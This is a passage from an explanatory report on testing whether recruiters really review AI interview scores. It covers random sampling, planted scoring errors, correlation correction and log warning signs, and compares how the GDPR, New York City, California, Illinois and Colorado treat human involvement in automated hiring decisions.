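The 20% means little without the pass rate of the applicants who advanced normally. If 60% of them pass, the selection process is sorting people usefully, although it still misses many who could do the job. If only 22% pass, choosing applicants at random would have worked almost as well. The 180 are not all mistakes, because an employer with ten jobs must turn down most good applicants anyway. The employer should also compare the interviewers' ratings of the two groups to see whether any of the rejected applicants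 would have beaten the people it hired.

The sample must be random. Interviewing from a second list of uncertain candidates, like the one in *Humble AI in the real-world*, may find more good applicants per interview, but those candidates aren't typical of all 900 who were rejected, so their pass rate can't be used to estimate the pass rate of the whole group.

The employer should draw the sample before it sends any rejections, because applicants who have been rejected may not come back. It also has to be willing to hire those who pass. If interviewers suspect that some applicants are there only for a test, they will judge those applicants differently from the rest.

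### Plant scoring errors

Another test measures whether reviewers catch scoring mistakes. An auditor collects transcripts from volunteers or from past applicants who have consented. Two experts should read each transcript without a score and agree on the right grade, to establish which scores are wrong. The auditor then attaches wrong scores to some of the transcripts, such as a 1 for a strong answer or a 5 for an empty one.

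The errors should run in both directions, as they did in Kupfer and colleagues' experiment, and should include problems that the software fails to flag. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes a definition of automation bias that includes both following a wrong recommendation (a commission error) and missing a problem because the system didn't point it out (an omission error). A transcript with half the answers missing and no warning would test for omission errors.

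If the auditor plants 20 errors and reviewers catch six, the detection rate is 30%, with a 95% interval of about 15% to 52%. Even at the top of that interval, reviewers would miss nearly half the errors. The auditor also has to include files with correct scores and count how many of these the reviewers challenge, because a reviewer who objects to every score would catch all 20 errors without being able to tell wrong scores from correct ones.

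Reviewers will probably catch a larger share of planted errors than of real ones, because an auditor has to plant errors that experts agree on, and those are easier to spot. A poor result is therefore more informative than a good one. If reviewers accept a 5 for an answer that doesn't address the question, they won't notice when the software gives a 4 instead of a 3.

Kupfer and colleagues suggest using planted errors as a remedy too, by showing people the ones they overlooked. This would give recruiters the experience of failure that helped in the process-control experiments. The employer must keep planted scores out of live decisions, or correct them before anyone acts on them.

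### Compare scores with job performance

None of these tests shows whether the score predicts good work. To find that out, the employer has to compare scores with later job performance. Rejected applicants have no job performance to compare, which makes the correlation look weaker than it is.

The table shows how much weaker the correlation is for employers that hire at random from everyone above a cut-off, and how many hires are needed for an 80% chance of detecting it.

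| People hired from | Correlation seen if the true one is .40 | Hires needed | Correlation seen if the true one is .24 | Hires needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All applicants | .40 | 47 | .24 | 135 |
| Top half by score | .25 | 120 | .15 | 360 |
| Top tenth by score | .18 | 250 | .10 | 765 |

An employer with a strict cut-off could easily conclude that a useful score is worthless. Psychologists use a standard correction for this:

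corrected r = u·r / √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

Here r is the correlation among hires, and u is the standard deviation of scores among all applicants divided by the standard deviation among hires. If the standard deviation is twice as large among applicants as among hires, u is 2, and an observed correlation of .15 becomes .29.

The correction assumes that the relation between score and performance is the same across the whole range, and that the employer selected people on the score alone. Most employers don't meet the second assumption. If recruiters hire low scorers only when they are outstanding in some other way, those people will do well, and the score will look less valid than it is, even after the correction. Low scorers who were hired after advancing at random provide better evidence, because their other qualities played no part in getting them to the interview. There will be few of them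 in any one year, so the employer should keep following them.

### Check each group separately

An employer should repeat these tests separately for women and men, and for each ethnic and age group for which it may lawfully hold data, because reviewers may accept low scores for one group but question them for another.

Suppose reviewers who can't see the score shortlist 20% of low-scoring men and 20% of low-scoring women. When reviewers can see it, they shortlist 8% of the men and 2% of the women. Their rates of agreement with the score look similar, at 92% for men and 98% for women. But seeing the score has led them to reject 12 of every 20 men and 18 of every 20 women they would otherwise have shortlisted. An employer can detect this only by comparing their decisions with those made without the score.

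It also helps to examine each stage separately. If Kaya and Bogers had calculated only a single figure for everyone the Danish recruiters contacted, they would have missed that the AI's list was more skewed than the recruiters' choices.

Pass rates for small groups are imprecise. If only ten of the 45 randomly advanced applicants are from a minority and two of them pass, the 95% interval for their pass rate runs from about 6% to 51%. The employer can sample more people from smaller groups and then weight the results to match the pool of rejected applicants.

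### Warning signs and records

Full tests take months, but an employer can find some problems in a day from the system's logs. The clearest sign is a review time of seconds. A recruiter who rejects 60 applicants in 20 minutes has spent an average of 20 seconds on each and can't have read transcripts that take ten minutes. In Kupfer and colleagues' experiment, people who chose better tended to spend more time on the applicants' profiles and details, click more there and open more of those pages, with correlations of .28 to .49. Long review times prove less, because a recruiter may leave a file open without reading it.

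Other signs are transcripts that nobody opens, rejections entered in bulk, and written reasons that repeat the AI summary almost word for word. An auditor should also look for ratings that a recruiter entered after the decision or changed soon after the AI score appeared. Each of these can have an innocent explanation, so the auditor should ask the recruiter before drawing a conclusion.

The tests depend on records that many employers don't keep. TechTarget's *AI hiring needs a decision trail* recommends that employers be able to reconstruct the questions, the applicant's answers, what the AI highlighted, what the recruiter reviewed and where human judgement entered the process. They should also record the settings, exceptions and overrides, and whether they used the score as a cut-off, a ranking or one input among several.

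For an audit, the most useful additions are the time the recruiter locked the rating and the time the score became visible. Without both, the employer can't show that a rating was independent. The employer should also keep the original score when someone corrects it, and record which version of the model and rubric produced each score. Without the version, a mid-year software update could look like a change in the applicants or the recruiters.

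## What the law counts as a human decision

The time a recruiter spends on a file can also matter legally, because some rights and duties apply only when software makes a decision or strongly influences it. Suppose an applicant gets 41 out of 100 in an AI interview. A recruiter sees the score, spends 20 seconds on the file and rejects the applicant. The employer's records name the recruiter as the person who decided, but that is enough to make it legally a human decision in only some places.

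### The European Union

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The preamble lists "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention" as an example. Employers can still fully automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, if the law authorises it, or if the applicant explicitly consents. When they rely on a contract or on consent, they must let the applicant have a person intervene, give their side and contest the decision.

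Taken literally, "solely" would let an employer avoid Article 22 by having a recruiter click "reject". The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made this harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay loans. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told her that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions. The CJEU ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

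The judges wanted to close a gap. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score, and the lender couldn't, because it generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling rests on a German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The applicant who scored 41 may therefore need to know what happens to others with similar scores. If the recruiter rejects nearly all of them, the score probably plays what the CJEU called "a determining role", but the employer has a better argument that a person decided if a third of them advance.

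A high rejection rate doesn't prove that the score caused the rejections. An employer that has run a test in which half of its recruiters couldn't see the score could show a court how strongly recruiters draw on it.

How far the judgment applies to AI interviews is also unsettled. It extended Article 22 to service providers that generate scores, according to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, so an interview vendor might be making automated decisions too. But SCHUFA was independent of the lenders, while a vendor may score applicants on the employer's behalf with a rubric the employer chose. The employer can then explain the score itself, which narrows the gap that worried the judges. A court might then look only at what the recruiter did. Under older guidance from EU data-protection authorities, human involvement must be more than a token gesture and come from someone able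 to change the decision, so a twenty-second review would be hard to defend.

The EU's AI Act classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Software that profiles people, as interview scoring normally does, remains high-risk even if the employer calls its score one input among several. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output.

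Article 14 has no test of whether a person or a machine made a particular decision, so it wouldn't settle who rejected the applicant. The 20 seconds would only be evidence that oversight was failing. A duty to make people aware of automation bias may also achieve little, since warnings didn't improve people's choices in Kupfer and colleagues' experiment. None of this applies to recruitment software yet. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) mentions that EU bodies reached a political agreement in May 2026 to delay the Act. The high-risk duties for recruitment now start on 2 December 2027.

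### New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decision-making in hiring and promotion. Employers that use such a tool must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and notify candidates.

The city's rules apply the quoted words to a score only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors, including a person's judgment. An employer that splits the weight equally between the AI score and the interviewer's rating therefore falls outside the law.

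In the 20-second case, the employer could say that the recruiter also looked at the résumé and that its policy gives the résumé and the score equal weight. The score probably carried much more weight in practice, but the definition doesn't specify whether the policy's weight or the actual weight counts. If the policy's weight counts, the city would treat this as a human decision.

Because employers apply this test to themselves, the city may never learn of a tool that should have had an audit. The New York State Comptroller audited the law's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that his auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations where the city had found one. The city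 had particular trouble when employers didn't disclose that they used AI, according to the Comptroller's newsletter, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) republished. These figures don't show how many other employers decided that the law didn't apply to them.

### California and Illinois

From 1 January 2027, California's privacy regulations impose requirements on employers that are covered by the state's privacy law and use software to replace or substantially replace human decision-making. To avoid these requirements, an employer needs a human reviewer who knows how to interpret the software's output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

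The regulations would probably apply even if the recruiter in the example understands the score and has the authority to ignore it, because 20 seconds isn't enough to analyse an interview. This is less certain if the recruiter spent those seconds confirming that the applicant lacked a required licence. The regulations set no minimum time, and 20 seconds may be enough to check such a simple fact.

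California's civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025, also cover software that merely helps a person decide, so an employer can't defend a discriminatory rejection by showing that a recruiter made it. Since January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has barred employers from using AI in hiring in ways that have a discriminatory effect and required them to tell applicants about the AI, whether or not a person makes the final decision.

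One duty in an older Illinois law on video interviews does depend on the recruiter's role. Employers must report applicants' race and ethnicity to the state if they rely solely on AI analysis of a video to choose whom to interview in person. An employer could argue that the recruiter's 20-second look exempts it from reporting, but it would still need the applicant's consent to the AI analysis.

California's legislature passed another bill in 2026, SB 947, which bars employers from relying "solely" on software and adds duties when they rely on it "primarily", according to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026). The added duties would cover more token reviews than a ban on sole reliance could, but the bill concerns discipline and dismissal, so it wouldn't help a rejected applicant.

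### Colorado

Colorado has the broadest test. Its *Senate Bill 26-189*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers software that "materially influences" an employment decision. To meet this test, the software's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people.

The state's attorney general adopted rules on 19 November 2026 that presume material influence when software scores a person and the score is "reviewed by the Deployer before or during the decision-making process", according to Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*. The employer, as the deployer, can rebut the presumption with evidence of what else the recruiter looked at, how much time they had, and whether they had the authority to disagree.

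The recruiter saw the score of 41, so the presumption applies, and a log showing a 20-second review would make it very hard to rebut. A longer review might not be enough either. Under the October 2026 draft of the rules, the presumption applied to a promotion tool even if the manager also interviewed everyone and reviewed their files, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026).

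Colorado also treats equal weights differently from New York City, where they would exempt an employer. An August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) included a sample of the notice an employer must give, written for a rejected candidate whose automated score was "equally weighted" with the interviewers' scores.

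The Colorado law probably still covers an employer that hides the score until the recruiter has locked a rating if a formula then adds the two together, because the score still affects the outcome. The law may not cover an employer that uses AI only to produce transcripts and summaries, because it exempts software that organises information for people without producing a score or other inference that materially influences the decision.

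The law doesn't ban automated rejections. Employers must tell applicants in advance that they use such software, explain its role within 30 days of a rejection, and offer "meaningful human review" on request if that is commercially reasonable. The reviewer needs training and the authority to override the decision, must consider the available primary evidence, and must not "default to the system output". For an AI interview, that evidence would presumably include the transcript or recording, so another 20-second look wouldn't meet the requirement.

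Applicants can also ask how to correct inaccurate personal data, but employers don't have to correct scores. If the software garbled an answer, the applicant could try to have the transcript corrected and then ask the reviewer to reconsider the result.

The table shows whether each test would probably cover the rejection if the recruiter had spent less or more time on it.

| Rule | Nobody opens the file | 20 seconds on the file | Ten minutes with the transcript |
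| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes | Unsettled | Probably not |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Yes | Unsettled | Only if the score counts most |
| California privacy regulations | Yes | Probably | Probably not |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Yes | Almost certainly | Yes, unless the employer rebuts the presumption |

### The vendor's liability

US discrimination law applies to hiring decisions whether people or software make them, but it mainly targets employers. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a rejected applicant is trying to hold the software vendor responsible too. He and other plaintiffs allege that Workday's screening tools disproportionately reject people because of race, age, disability and other protected characteristics.

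Workday argued that it wasn't the applicants' employer. A federal court in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday could be its customers' agent, because the customers had plausibly delegated to it the job of rejecting and advancing candidates. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* reports that the court relied heavily on how much the software automated and decided. On that reasoning, a 20-second review strengthens the case against a vendor because it suggests that the employer had handed over the decision, while a review in which the recruiter read the transcript and disagreed with some scores would weaken it.

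In May 2025, the court provisionally allowed the age-discrimination claim to go ahead as a collective action, which other applicants can join. Workday can ask the court to reconsider after the two sides have exchanged evidence. Workday has also argued that the federal age-discrimination law doesn't let applicants sue over a practice that merely has a worse effect on older people, and two federal appeals courts have taken that view, according to HR Dive. The latest ruling, in June 2026, concerned another motion to dismiss, according to the law firm Duane Morris. No court has yet decided in this case whether the software discriminated or whether Workday was in fact an agent.

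Colorado's new law requires courts to divide fault between the employer and the vendor in discrimination cases under state law. The vendor is liable only if the employer used the software as the vendor intended. Neither can use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the other. A vendor that advertises its scores as a way to choose whom to reject will therefore find it harder to blame a customer for using them that way.

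### Whether a required reviewer helps applicants

Requiring a human reviewer can make a flawed tool look legitimate. Under Article 22 and California's privacy regulations, enough human involvement exempts the employer from the rules, so employers have a reason to do only as little review as will qualify. If the recruiter then follows the score, as participants in several of the experiments did, the applicant gets the same rejection but loses the right to contest it under those rules. Kathleen Creel's suspicion that human involvement is partly a legal defence fits these rules well.

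Employers can fairly object that Colorado goes too far, because the score may have changed nothing if a recruiter assessed the applicant independently and reached the same result as the software. At a hearing in October 2026, some speakers urged Colorado to consider whether employers relied on the software, according to The Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026). Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, called on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for a narrower presumption. But only the employer has the logs and locked ratings that could show the recruiter's assessment was independent. An applicant can't prove what a recruiter was thinking, so it makes sense to put the burden of proof on the employer.

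The best argument for requiring a reviewer is that it gives applicants someone to appeal to. An applicant may be able to tell the reviewer that the connection failed halfway through an answer, or that the software misheard the name of a programming language. This kind of information justifies overriding a score, and a recruiter working through a list usually doesn't have it.

Reviewing rejections only on request also takes much less time than reviewing all of them. If an employer rejects 900 applicants, reading every transcript at ten minutes each takes 150 hours. If 5% of those applicants appeal and the employer spends half an hour on each case, three times as long, the total is about 23 hours.

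Appeals only help applicants who know they have been rejected and suspect a mistake. In Greenhouse's survey, about half of those who had completed an AI interview never heard back, so Colorado's duty to explain rejections matters as much as the review. Even a well-informed applicant can't see that a tool gives slightly lower scores to everyone with a certain accent. A reviewer who handles one appeal at a time will probably miss it too, so finding such a bias takes an audit of many decisions.

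Speakers at the Colorado hearing also disagreed about whether to judge a review by its independence and quality or by whether the reviewer changes the result. Counting changed results would be a mistake, because it can't separate careful reviewers from careless ones any better than an agreement rate can. The state could learn more by checking which evidence the reviewers opened.

A right to review is therefore worth having, provided it doesn't release employers from their other duties. Colorado's law comes closest to this. An employer that rebuts the presumption escapes the duties to explain and review, but the law states that complying with it is no defence to a discrimination claim.

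Only the attorney general can enforce the notice and review duties, and the law gives applicants no new right to sue. Employers usually get 60 days to fix a violation before enforcement begins. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for this work in the first fiscal year, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. A pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI could affect enforcement, according to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026).
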